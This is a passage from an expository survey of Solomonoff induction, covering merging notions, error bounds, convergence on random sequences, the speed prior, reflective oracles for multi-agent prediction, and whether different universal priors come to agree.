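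Strong merging limits the difference between two probabilities, but not their ratio. In an example from *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007), a 1 has true probability 1/(2n³) at step n, so there is a 45 per cent chance that no 1 ever occurs. On that all-zero sequence, M's probability for a 1 also goes to 0, but it is at least 1/n² up to a constant factor. M therefore overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. This would matter to somebody pricing insurance against the rare event. For the symbols that do occur, however, the ratio of the two probabilities converges to 1.

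### Weak and almost weak merging

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced a less demanding notion, weak merging, in 1994. It requires that, for each fixed d, the largest difference between the forecast and true probabilities over all events about the next d symbols goes to 0. Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky showed in 1996 that checking d = 1 is enough. They also defined almost weak merging, which only requires the average of the differences over time to go to 0. The forecasts may then be far off at infinitely many steps, as long as the share of such steps goes to 0.

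The thesis links each notion to how fast the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) may fall as the history grows. Each condition in the table must hold with μ-probability 1.

| Behaviour of ξ(x)/μ(x) | Agreement that follows |
|---|---|
| It does not go to 0 | Strong merging |
| The factor by which it changes at each step goes to 1 | Weak merging |
| It falls more slowly than any exponential | Almost weak merging |

The law that makes all ravens black gives a run of n black ravens probability 1, and Laplace's rule gives it probability 1/(n + 1). The ratio of the second probability to the first goes to 0 as n grows, so Laplace's rule does not merge strongly with that law. It does merge weakly, because the next black raven changes the ratio by a factor of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which goes to 1.

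The thesis uses an example from Daniil Ryabko and Hutter to separate weak from almost weak merging. The true law produces only 1s. The predictor gives a 1 probability 1 at every step except steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives a 1 probability 1/2. A million symbols include seven such steps, so the ratio of the predictor's probability to the true one is 2^(−7), or 1/128, which is far from an exponential fall. The average error goes to 0, so there is almost weak merging, but the forecast is still off by 1/2 at every power of ten, so there is no weak merging.

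Dominance is a stronger condition than strong merging requires, because the ratio must stay above a positive constant on every string, however unlikely. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails and is fair from then on, while the predictor treats it as fair throughout. On a run of t heads the ratio is (3/4)^t, so the predictor doesn't dominate the true law. But with probability 1 tails eventually comes up, and the two laws are identical afterwards, so strong merging still holds.

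### Fast and slow convergence

The thesis describes M's convergence as both fast and slow. It is fast in the sense that the expected total error is finite and usually modest. Hutter and Muchnik add that the total is unlikely to exceed its bound by much. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the true and forecast probabilities. When the true probability is 1/2, a Hellinger distance of 0.01 corresponds to a forecast of about 0.6. For a law with a 100-bit program, the expected number of steps with an error at least this large is at most 6,931, and the chance of 8,931 or more such steps is below 1 in 20,000.

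A sequence of only 0s shows why convergence is also slow. After n zeros, M still gives some probability to a 1, because a program of about K(n) bits prints n zeros and then a 1. Hutter and Muchnik show that this probability is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

M's probability for a 1 after n zeros doesn't fall smoothly as n grows. A typical n near 10^100 has no description much shorter than its 333 binary digits, and the probability at that n is below about 2^(−333). But 10^100 itself has a short description. If its program takes 50 bits, the probability after exactly 10^100 zeros is about 2^(−50), vastly higher than at most neighbouring steps.

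By Kraft's inequality the numbers 2^(−K(n)) have a finite sum, in line with the bound on total error, but the remaining sum shrinks more slowly than any computable function that decreases to 0. Let f be such a function, and let n be the first number at which f is below 2^(−k). A program can find n from k, and describing k takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits, so the doubt after n zeros is at least a constant times 1/k², which for large k is far more than 2^(−k). The total doubt remaining after any earlier step includes this term, so from some point on it always exceeds f. The thesis states a lower bound of this size for the doubt at each step, rather than for the total remaining doubt. That can't be right, because doubts that large would add up to infinity.

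### No date for the last error

A limit on the number of errors does not determine when they occur. For example, a law that prints 10^100 zeros and then 1s for ever has a program only slightly longer than one that computes 10^100. M soon gives each 0 a probability close to 1, and continues to do so until it is wrong at step 10^100 + 1. Until that step the history is the same as under the law that prints only 0s, so no amount of past success could have ruled out the error.

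Knowing the length of μ's program wouldn't help either, because no computable formula can convert that length into a time after which M makes no more wrong guesses. The largest number that a program of at most k bits can specify grows faster than any computable function of k, and a law that switches at that number has a program not much longer than k bits.

Narrower classes do allow statements about the error at a particular time. When Laplace's rule predicts independent tosses of a coin, its typical error after n tosses is of order 1/√n, so after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin its estimate is usually within about 0.01 of the true probability. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that M's universality rules out useful statements of this kind. They instead ask how much error is still to come, given the data so far.

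### Errors still to come

Let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest program that specifies μ when it has the history x as input. If x has length l, the expected total of future errors, measured by relative entropy, is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2,

plus a constant that depends only on the universal machine. The more the history reveals about the law, the smaller the bound.

The new bound can be far smaller than the original. Suppose a sequence repeats one random-looking picture for ever, where each picture is a single symbol of 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel. Specifying the picture takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors, although anybody would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Once the first picture is in the history x, K(μ|x) is a small constant, and the new bound is a constant that doesn't depend on the picture.

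A term like K(l) is necessary. When the earlier law that prints l zeros and then 1s has printed exactly l zeros, a program with this history as input can specify the law by counting the zeros, so K(μ|x) is tiny. But M gives the coming 1 a probability of only about 2^(−K(l)), because nothing in the history marks this as the step where the switch happens. The relative entropy at this step is therefore about K(l) ln 2.

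Chernov and colleagues prove a second bound that avoids the problem by changing the definition of conditional complexity. The program that finds μ from the history must also find the same μ from every longer history that begins the same way, so it can't depend on the present length. The second bound replaces K(l) with the complexity of the history's randomness deficiency. This deficiency is log₂(M(x)/μ(x)), rounded up to a whole number, and it is large when the history is untypical of μ. In the switching example, once the first 1 has appeared and for a typical l of 333 binary digits, K(l) adds about 340 bits to the first bound, while its replacement adds around a dozen to the second, apart from constants.

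A forecaster cannot use either bound as a stopping rule, because both contain the unknown law μ and no program can compute the complexities.

### What "with μ-probability 1" leaves out

A fair coin could land heads every time. M's probability for heads would then grow, while the correct probability stayed at 1/2. The convergence theorem allows this because it only says that the sequences on which M fails have a total μ-probability of 0. Chernov and colleagues prove that every computable law that gives each finite string a positive probability has such an exception, a computable sequence along which M's relative entropy at a single step grows without limit.

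The Martin-Löf random sequences are the obvious candidates for sequences on which convergence is guaranteed. A sequence is random in this sense, relative to μ, if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as the test that a fair coin's frequency of heads goes to 1/2. Levin showed that this is equivalent to there being a constant c such that M(x) is at most c·μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence. If μ is a fair coin, an endless run of heads doesn't meet this condition, because M(x) stays above a positive constant while μ(x) is 2^(−n) after n flips. The Martin-Löf random sequences together have μ-probability 1.

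On a Martin-Löf random sequence, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays between two positive constants, because randomness bounds it from above and dominance bounds it from below. It may still oscillate, in which case the forecasts need not converge. Textbooks nevertheless stated that M converges on every such sequence. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* (2003), Hutter asked whether this was true, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that the gap in the textbook proof could not be closed.

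Hutter and Muchnik found a counterexample for the fair coin. They start from some universal M and build a sequence α one symbol at a time. The n-th symbol is 0 if that keeps M's probability for the first n symbols at or below 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M's probabilities for the two continuations sum to at most its probability for the string so far, so the 1 stays within the limit whenever the 0 doesn't. α is therefore Martin-Löf random by Levin's definition.

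Let ν be the uniform distribution restricted to sequences that come before α in dictionary order. Wherever α continues with a 0, any sequence that shares α's prefix but continues with a 1 comes after α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty. No program can compute α, but programs can approach it from below, so ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and can be included in a universal mixture. Mixing ν and M with weights of 8/9 and 1/9 gives another universal semimeasure. It assigns the next 0 a probability of at least 2/3 whenever α continues with 01, which happens at about a quarter of all steps, although the correct probability is always 1/2.

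This left open whether a better choice of universal mixture would avoid the failure. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence. They did not settle the case of universal semimeasures that are not mixtures. But they cite a result of Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on all 2-random sequences, which are those that pass even the tests a program could carry out if it had the answers to the halting problem.

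The failures don't affect the guarantee for somebody watching a real coin, since the coin produces such a sequence with probability 0. But they show that the set of sequences on which M converges does not contain all the Martin-Löf random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik also prove that M converges on some sequences that are not random, so neither set contains the other.

### Predictors that succeed on every random sequence

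Hutter and Muchnik construct another predictor, W, which converges to μ on every μ-Martin-Löf random sequence, for every computable law μ. W mixes a smaller class than M does, made up of semimeasures that are nearly proper probability laws. It is lower semicomputable but not universal, since it doesn't dominate all the semimeasures that M dominates. However, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists W's rate of convergence on μ-Martin-Löf random sequences as unknown.

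If a computable law ξ dominates μ, its total error is finite on every Martin-Löf random sequence. A program can approximate the total error along a sequence from below, and the expected total is finite, so a sequence with infinite total error would fail a statistical test that a program can carry out. Martin-Löf random sequences pass all such tests. The argument doesn't work for M, because M's conditional probabilities are not computable and its total error doesn't define such a test.

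Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, use this connection to characterise both Martin-Löf randomness and a related notion, Schnorr randomness, through weak merging between computable laws. Their criterion is whether the relative entropies of the one-step forecasts have a finite sum along an individual sequence. The proof of Solomonoff's bound adds up the same terms but averages over all sequences.

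Zaffora Blando (2022), in *Bayesian merging of opinions and algorithmic randomness*, considers two computable Bayesian predictors with different priors. She argues that if they agree on which sequences are random, they expect the same overall regularities in the data, so their priors are compatible in a way that leads their opinions to merge.

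## Which environments the guarantee covers

The convergence theorem assumes that the true law μ belongs to a countable class, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This assumption replaces exchangeability and stationarity. The theorem requires μ to have positive weight in the mixture, and a mixture can give positive weight to every law in a class only if the class is countable. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most ten laws can have a weight of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. A list in order of weight therefore includes every law with positive weight.

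The computable laws are countable because each has a program, and programs are finite strings. According to Hutter, they include all of today's valid theories of physics. Daniil Ryabko (2009) points out in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* that a mixture over any countable class of laws, computable or not, merges strongly with every law in the class, as long as every weight is positive.

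For sequences from outside the class, the weights can determine whether the mixture succeeds. In one of Ryabko's examples, law number k produces k zeros and then 1s forever. The all-zeros sequence is not in this class. If the weights fall like 1/k², the mixture's probability for a 1 after n zeros is about 1/n, which approaches the correct value of 0, but if they fall like 2^(−k), that probability stays at 1/2.

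### Changes at random times

An environment can change its behaviour and still follow a single computable law. Suppose a device repeats its last symbol with probability 0.99 and switches to the other symbol with probability 0.01. A short program can calculate the probability of any string under this law, so M's probability of a repetition converges to 0.99.

This forecast does not indicate when a switch is coming. Even someone who knows μ can do no better than always guess that the last symbol will repeat, which is wrong about 10,000 times in a million steps. The theorem only guarantees that M will eventually predict about as well as μ does.

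Some changes are also hard to notice afterwards. Suppose the device tosses one of two coins, which land 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and swaps coins with probability 0.01 before each toss. After a long run of 1s, somebody who knows this law but can't see the coins needs two 0s in a row before a swap becomes about as likely as not. M's forecasts eventually have the same delay. They still converge if the chance of a swap varies, for example by being higher in winter or falling over the years, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

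### Breaks at arbitrary times

Now suppose the two coins swap ten times in the first million tosses, at times that follow no rule, and M is compared with a predictor that is given all ten times. The law with these swaps is computable, because its program can contain a list of the swap times. A number up to a million takes about 20 bits, so the list adds about 200 bits to the program. Each bit adds (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, to the bound on the expected total squared error, so the ten swaps add about 69 to the bound, or 6.9 each.

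This error arises because the posterior weights take several tosses to adjust after a swap. Just before the swap, the law that includes it has about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise identical law without it. After the swap, each toss that shows the newly favoured symbol multiplies the odds for the law with the swap by 9, and every other toss divides them by 9. The natural logarithm of the odds grows by 1.76 per toss on average, so it takes about eight tosses to grow by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, and make the odds even. Until then the forecast is off by up to 0.8, which gives a total squared error of about 5.

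The number of bits depends on how the program stores the times. A code that ignores the order of the list takes only about 178 bits. If the program doesn't contain the limit of a million, Hutter's general bound for whole numbers gives about 29 bits, apart from a constant, for a time near a million. A time with a short description, such as exactly 500,000, takes far fewer. A break that introduces entirely new behaviour takes more bits because the program has to describe that behaviour too.

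M also contains laws under which the swaps are random, and these can be specified without a list. Under one such law, the coins swap with probability 1/100,000 before each toss. This law gives the actual pattern of ten swaps a probability of about e^(−125), so it gives every string of a million tosses at least e^(−125) times the probability that the law with the list gives it. By the dominance argument, M's expected total squared error over those tosses is at most about 63, plus a small amount for the program of the random-swap law.

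If ten arbitrary swaps occur in every million tosses forever, no finite list contains them all, and the law that specifies their exact times may be uncomputable. The random-swap law still keeps M's expected squared error per toss below 0.0001 in the long run, but the total expected squared error grows without limit.

When arbitrary interruptions become rarer, the average error can go to 0. Ryabko considers all sequences in which fewer than √n of the first n symbols are 0s. From the second step on, his predictor assigns probability 1/n to a 0 at step n. The first million steps contain fewer than 1,000 0s, and each adds at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, to the relative entropy. The average squared error over these steps is therefore below 0.007, and it goes to 0 as the sequence continues. This class is uncountable and has no symmetry, so good predictions on average require neither countability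 nor symmetry.

### Classes defined by a symmetry

By de Finetti's theorem, predicting under exchangeability means predicting a coin of unknown bias. There are uncountably many such coins, one for each bias between 0 and 1, and Ryabko shows that no predictor merges strongly with all of them. A coin with bias p produces, with probability 1, a sequence in which the share of 1s approaches p. A predictor that merges strongly with this coin must therefore give the set of all such sequences a positive probability from the start. The sets for different biases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. By the same counting argument as for the weights, only countably many of these probabilities can be positive, so the predictor can merge strongly with only countably many coins.

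Laplace's rule merges weakly with every coin because the observed frequency approaches the bias with probability 1. Compared with full merging, weak merging gives up only the guarantee of agreement on questions about the distant future, such as whether all ravens are black.

Uncountably many coins are still easy to predict one step at a time, because short records can't distinguish most of them. To measure this, Ryabko finds the highest probability that any law in the class gives each string of length n, and adds these probabilities to get c. He constructs a predictor whose relative entropy over n steps is at most about ln c + 2 ln n. For coins, c is at most n + 1, so the bound grows only logarithmically. For the class of all individual sequences, c is 2^n, and no predictor works.

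Prediction is sometimes possible even when c is large. The sequences that are all 0s from some point on also have c = 2^n, since their first n symbols can be anything. But this class is countable, so a mixture merges strongly with every law in it.

Stationary laws are harder to predict than coin flips. In 1988, Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor whose average error goes to 0 for every stationary law over a finite alphabet. It mixes, for every k, predictors that use only the last k symbols. Longer memories approximate a stationary law better, and the mixture relies more on them as the record grows. He also proved that no predictor's error at each step, as opposed to its average error, goes to 0 for all these laws. In *Predicting the outcomes of every process…*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) report both results and add that David Bailey independently obtained the negative result in an unpublished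 1976 thesis.

A Markov chain adapted from their paper shows why the errors can continue. From state j, the chain moves to state j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to state 1. A run that starts in state 1 therefore reaches state j with probability 1/j². State 1 prints a marker. Each later state has its own symbol, fixed in advance by a coin toss, and prints it on every visit. If the chain starts from its long-run distribution, its output is stationary.

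Somebody who knows all the symbols can predict the next one almost perfectly during a long run. Anybody else can't learn a state's symbol from the record until the chain first reaches that state. There are infinitely many states, so these first visits never end, and the predictor's error on them averages about 1/2. But they become rare, because the longest run in a million steps typically reaches only about state 900, which means about one step in a thousand shows a new state. The average error therefore goes to 0 even though large errors keep occurring.

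If a program can generate the symbols of all the states, the law of the chain is computable, and M's error goes to 0 at every step. M can do this because there are only countably many such chains.

The restriction to stationary laws is a problem if the predictor belongs to an agent. Daniil Ryabko notes that when an agent explores and its environment responds to its actions, the responses are necessarily non-stationary. Methods designed for stationary data therefore don't apply directly.

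### Coins with an uncomputable bias

Most coins have a bias that no program can compute, so M gives their laws no weight. M still predicts their tosses well because it includes coins with computable biases very close to theirs.

If a coin's bias is uncomputable and close to 1/2, rounding it to ten binary digits changes it by less than 0.0005. Over a million tosses, the relative entropy between the true coin and the rounded one is at most about 0.5 nats. Specifying the ten digits takes 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. The sum, 7.4 nats, limits the total expected squared error to about 3.7, not counting the rest of the coin's program. Each time the number of tosses quadruples, about one more digit is worth including, so the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

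Hutter has a more general argument, which compares M with any computable mixture ξ. Since ξ is itself in M's class, M gives every string at least 2^(−K(ξ)) times the probability that ξ gives it. For every law μ, computable or not, M's relative entropy over n steps is therefore at most that of ξ plus

K(ξ) ln 2,

apart from a constant that depends on the universal machine. If Laplace's rule has a 100-bit program, this adds 34.7 to its bound on squared error. Over a million tosses of any coin, M's expected total is therefore at most about 42, compared with 6.9 for Laplace's rule.

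The same comparison works with Boris Ryabko's predictor in place of Laplace's rule, because a program can compute Ryabko's predictor to any precision. M's average error therefore goes to 0 for every stationary law, including uncomputable ones. For computable laws, M also has the stronger guarantees of the previous sections. By the argument about the sets T, M can merge strongly with only countably many coins, so it agrees with most uncomputable coins only in forecasts about the near future.

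### The diagonal argument

The construction used against a computable mixture in Section 1 works against any predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version from a 2006 paper by Shane Legg, in which the next symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 0 a probability below 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

For Laplace's rule, this sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule starts with probability 1/2 for each symbol, so the first symbol is 1. It then gives 0 a probability of 1/3, so the second symbol is 0. The probabilities are now equal again, so the third symbol is 1, and the pattern repeats. A predictor that uses Laplace's rule and guesses 0 when the probabilities are tied is wrong every time.

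If the predictor is computable, a program can generate such a sequence, with the same allowance for rounding errors as in Section 1. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence, although another computable predictor predicts that sequence perfectly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

Predicting with M gives only finitely many wrong guesses on any computable sequence. If a program could compute M, it could also generate a sequence on which M's predictions keep failing, which would contradict this. So M is not computable. Such a sequence does exist, but no program can generate it.

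A predictor even less computable than M would not remove the limit. Hutter considers approximable functions, which a program can estimate with values that eventually converge but may rise and fall along the way. He states that no approximable semimeasure dominates all approximable laws, so widening the class of environments to include all such laws would require a predictor that is not approximable.

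Ryabko and Ryabko use the diagonal argument to show that no predictor can succeed on every source that at least one stationary law predicts well. Given any infinite sequence, the chain described above can be made to print the j-th symbol in state j, without a marker for state 1. The probability that the chain starts in state 1 and moves forward for n steps falls only like 1/n². The relative entropy of this stationary law on the sequence therefore grows only like 2 ln n, and its average goes to 0. Since such a law exists for every sequence, the predictor would have to succeed on all sequences, which is impossible.

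The goal becomes achievable if each chain has only finitely many states. Another approach, prediction with expert advice, makes no assumption about the sequence but requires only that the predictor do about as well as the best of a given set of experts.

### Penalising slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) is a variant of M that a program can compute. It divides the weight of each program by the time the program takes to print the string x:

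S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (running time of p).

To estimate S(x), we can run all the relevant programs for N steps. Programs that haven't printed x by then take more than N steps, so together they add less than 1/N to the sum. M has no such limit on the contribution of slow programs.

The speed prior S still predicts sequences that a program can generate reasonably quickly. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols in at most n² steps. Then S gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n². Each wrong guess at least halves the probability, so S makes at most 140 wrong guesses over a million symbols, compared with 100 for M. The number of wrong guesses can keep growing with n, but only logarithmically. If the program takes 2^n steps, the bound allows a wrong guess at every symbol.

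*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the speed prior merges almost weakly with every law whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It loses strong merging because printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so S(x) is at most M(x)/n. The speed prior's probability for a run of n black ravens therefore goes to 0 as n grows, so, like Laplace's rule, it gives the hypothesis that all ravens are black a probability of 0.

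The diagonal argument also applies to the speed prior, so the speed prior fails on some computable sequence. However, every program that generates this sequence takes more than polynomial time.

### Environments that contain other predictors

Other agents can make an environment uncomputable. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 in every round. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Each uses M to guess the other's choice from the history, then makes the choice that would win if the guess is right.

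At least one player guesses wrong in every round, because if both guessed right, both would win, which is impossible. If a program could generate the history of the game, M would eventually give each upcoming pair of choices a probability close to 1, and both players would guess right. So no program can generate it. The convergence theorem doesn't help either player, because each faces an opponent outside M's class.

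In game theory, this is an instance of the grain-of-truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer raised in 1993. Each player's beliefs must give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. But those strategies are best responses to the other players' own beliefs, which include beliefs about the first player's strategy. Adding the strategies based on M to the class produces a new mixture, and the best responses to it may again lie outside the class.

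*Reflective Oracles* (2015) offers a solution. In computability theory, an oracle is an imagined device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this machine output 1 with a probability above p?", where the machine may itself consult the oracle. If the machine always produces an output, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

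The oracle's random answers prevent the contradiction that a diagonal argument would otherwise produce. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would make it output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle meets these conditions for all machines at once.

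*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, defines a universal mixture over the class of environments that a machine with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute. The paper proves that a machine with the same oracle can also compute the policy of an agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture. An environment that contains other agents of this kind is therefore still in the class, and the mixture gives it positive weight.

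The oracle is not computable, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs one that a program can approximate in the limit. The thesis also considers agents that use Thompson sampling: they draw an environment at random according to the posterior weights and act optimally for it over some period. When several such agents interact in any computable environment, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know the environment's rules. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

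*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops the construction for computable games with successive moves, whether or not the players know the rules. The resulting mixture dominates every strategy in the class. The paper also uses the method to build an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

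*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. They use a mixture over "universes", each of which is a joint law for the agent and everything around it, including other agents that are still learning. If the mixture gives the true universe positive weight, the forecasts converge without any assumption of stationarity. Reflective oracles again provide a class in which this condition holds.

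An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical copies of an agent playing this game. Standard game theory treats their choices as independent and recommends defection, but an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under Solomonoff's weighting the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter program than one with dissimilar agents.

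## Whether different universal priors come to agree

Whether a law has a short program depends on the universal machine that runs it. A machine with a built-in command for the digits of π needs only a few bits to print them, while other machines need many more. Each universal machine therefore has its own universal prior, and nothing in the theory so far singles one out. The usual defence, that evidence eventually removes the difference, holds for any two universal priors chosen in advance but not for all universal priors together.

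### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and let K_U and K_V be the Kolmogorov complexities they define. U can imitate V once it has read a translator, a fixed string of k bits that describes V. If p is the shortest program that makes V produce some object, the translator followed by p makes U produce the same object. So

K_U ≤ K_V + k

for every object, with the same k. V can imitate U in the same way, perhaps with a translator of a different length. The two complexities of an object therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator. This is the invariance theorem.

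If both translators are at most 20 bits long, switching machines changes each law's weight 2^(−K) by a factor of at most 2^20, or about a million. The bound on M's expected total squared error changes by at most 6.9, and the bound on wrong guesses for a deterministic sequence by at most 20. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that in this sense prediction works with any universal machine.

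The translators can also be very long. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* considers a string s of a million random bits. An ordinary machine fed with coin tosses prints s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second, odd machine prints s when its program is 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The odd machine is universal, because it can imitate the ordinary machine with a translator that is just a single 1, but it prints s with a probability above 1/2. The ordinary machine needs a translator of about a million bits to imitate the odd one, because the translator has to contain s. Müller adds that such differences matter in artificial intelligence and physics, where the strings are often short.

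### Two priors and one sequence

Suppose that a computable law μ produces the data, and that two people predict them with universal mixtures ξ and ξ′. Both mixtures merge strongly with μ, with μ-probability 1. For any event A about the future,

|ξ(A|x) − ξ′(A|x)| ≤ |ξ(A|x) − μ(A|x)| + |ξ′(A|x) − μ(A|x)|,

and both terms on the right go to 0 as the history x grows. The two mixtures therefore merge with each other.

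The error bounds also limit the total disagreement between ξ and ξ′. If μ has weight 2^(−100) in ξ and 2^(−150) in ξ′, the squared differences between their forecasts have an expected total of at most (100 + 150) ln 2, or about 173. On average, the forecasts therefore differ by 0.1 or more at no more than about 17,300 steps.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't use μ. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they assign probability 0 to the same events. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, each of the two people then assigns probability 1 in advance to their opinions merging. Neth notes that two universal priors can still go on disagreeing on some individual sequences.

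The agreement extends a little beyond universal mixtures, because the proofs need only dominance. Wood and colleagues show that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate the whole class without being universal mixtures. To construct one, they take a universal mixture and set the probability of each first symbol to exactly 1/2. These probabilities sum to 1, whereas in a universal mixture the next-symbol probabilities sum to less than 1 after every string, including the empty one.

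### The mixing lemma

Leike and Hutter use a simple lemma to construct new universal priors. Let ξ be a universal mixture, let ρ be any law or semimeasure in the class, and let q and q′ be rational numbers with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. Then

qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. To see this, multiply all the weights in ξ by q and add q′ to the weight of ρ. Every law still has a positive weight, and the weights still add up to at most 1. Müller's odd machine does the same thing to an ordinary one, with q = q′ = 1/2.

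Now take any finite history x and any next symbol b. Let ρ be the law that prints x, then b, then 0s for ever. It is computable, because its program can simply contain x and b. The mixture

ξ′ = 0.01ξ + 0.99ρ

is therefore universal. It gives the string xb a probability of at least 0.99, and it gives x a probability of at most 1, so ξ′(b|x) is at least 0.99. After a million black ravens, for example, some universal prior gives a probability of 0.99 or more that the next raven isn't black.

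The weight on ρ can often be much smaller. If ξ gives the history a probability of 2^(−100), which is typical of 100 coin tosses, a weight of 2^(−93) on ρ is enough, because the history has already ruled out almost everything else to which ξ gave positive probability.

Somebody who sees no reason to prefer one universal prior might adopt all of them. Their beliefs then form a credal set, and their forecast is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. By the mixing lemma, this range contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1 after every finite history. The credal set is therefore almost vacuous at the start, and no finite amount of data narrows its forecast for the next symbol.

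This is compatible with the merging of any two universal priors. Each prior in the set converges to μ, but there is no time by which all of them have come close. The misleading prior ξ′ above was built to fit the history x. If the next symbol isn't b, the weight of ρ falls to 0 and ξ′ predicts exactly as ξ does from then on. But by then another prior in the set is just as misleading about the symbol after that.

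### Sets of priors that do contract

Sterkenburg shows that every universal mixture can be written with suitable weights over one fixed list of semimeasures. We can therefore compare priors law by law. Take a reference prior w with mixture ξ, and suppose that every prior w′ in some set satisfies

w(ν)/c ≤ w′(ν) ≤ c·w(ν)

for every ν on the list, with the same constant c throughout. The mixture ξ′ that belongs to w′ then gives every string at least 1/c of the probability that ξ gives it. For the posterior weights, this means

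w′(ν|x) = w′(ν) ν(x) / ξ′(x) ≤ c²·w(ν|x).

If a rival law's posterior weight goes to zero under the reference prior, it goes to zero under every prior in the set, because its weight under any of them is at most c² times its weight under the reference prior.

All the forecasts in the set also approach those of μ together. The error of ξ′ is at most the average difference between the forecasts of the individual laws and those of μ, weighted by w′(ν|x). This average is at most c² times the same average under w, which goes to 0 with μ-probability 1 because each law either loses its weight or comes to predict as μ does.

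The priors of finitely many machines form such a set. If the longest translator between any of them and the reference machine has k bits, we can take c = 2^k. With 20-bit translators, c² is 2^40, or about a trillion. Evidence can overcome this factor quickly because each observation multiplies the odds. For the alternating-block coin of Section 2, the natural logarithm of the odds against a fair coin grows by 0.368 per toss on average. The natural logarithm of 2^40 is 27.7, so the factor delays even the slowest prior by only about 75 tosses.

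No single c works for all universal priors, because the mixing lemma lets us turn a universal prior that gives a law weight 2^(−K) into one that gives it weight 0.99, however large K is.

Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld studied agreement within sets of priors in 1990, without reference to universal machines. Their paper *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (reprinted as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) investigates when conditional probabilities approach each other and approach certainty as data increase. In a companion paper, *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* (Seidenfeld and Schervish, 1990), they extend the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins from pairs of agents to larger communities and report that the kind of consensus depends on the size of the community.

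The extension to finitely many agents is easy, because the largest of finitely many differences goes to 0 if each of them does. With universal priors, though, a larger set can contract when a smaller one doesn't. The set of all priors within a factor c of w contracts even though it is uncountable. The set of all universal mixtures is countable, because a program approximates the weights of each one, but it doesn't contract.

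### Green and grue

Neth asks what a universal prior should predict after ten 0s. In Python, the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than the one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, so a prior based on Python favours another 0. On a different universal machine, the second program can be the shorter one, and a prior based on that machine would favour a 1.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in 1955. He called an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for the next one. "Green" seems simpler only because our language has a word for it. In a language where "grue" is the basic word, "green" needs the longer definition.

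Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that all universal priors agree in the long run. Neth cites Adam Elga's (2016) objection that long-run convergence does not remove subjectivity in the short run. After any finite number of green emeralds, we still have no argument that the next one is more likely to be green than blue. The mixing lemma supports Elga's objection because it provides, for every finite history, a universal prior that predicts differently.

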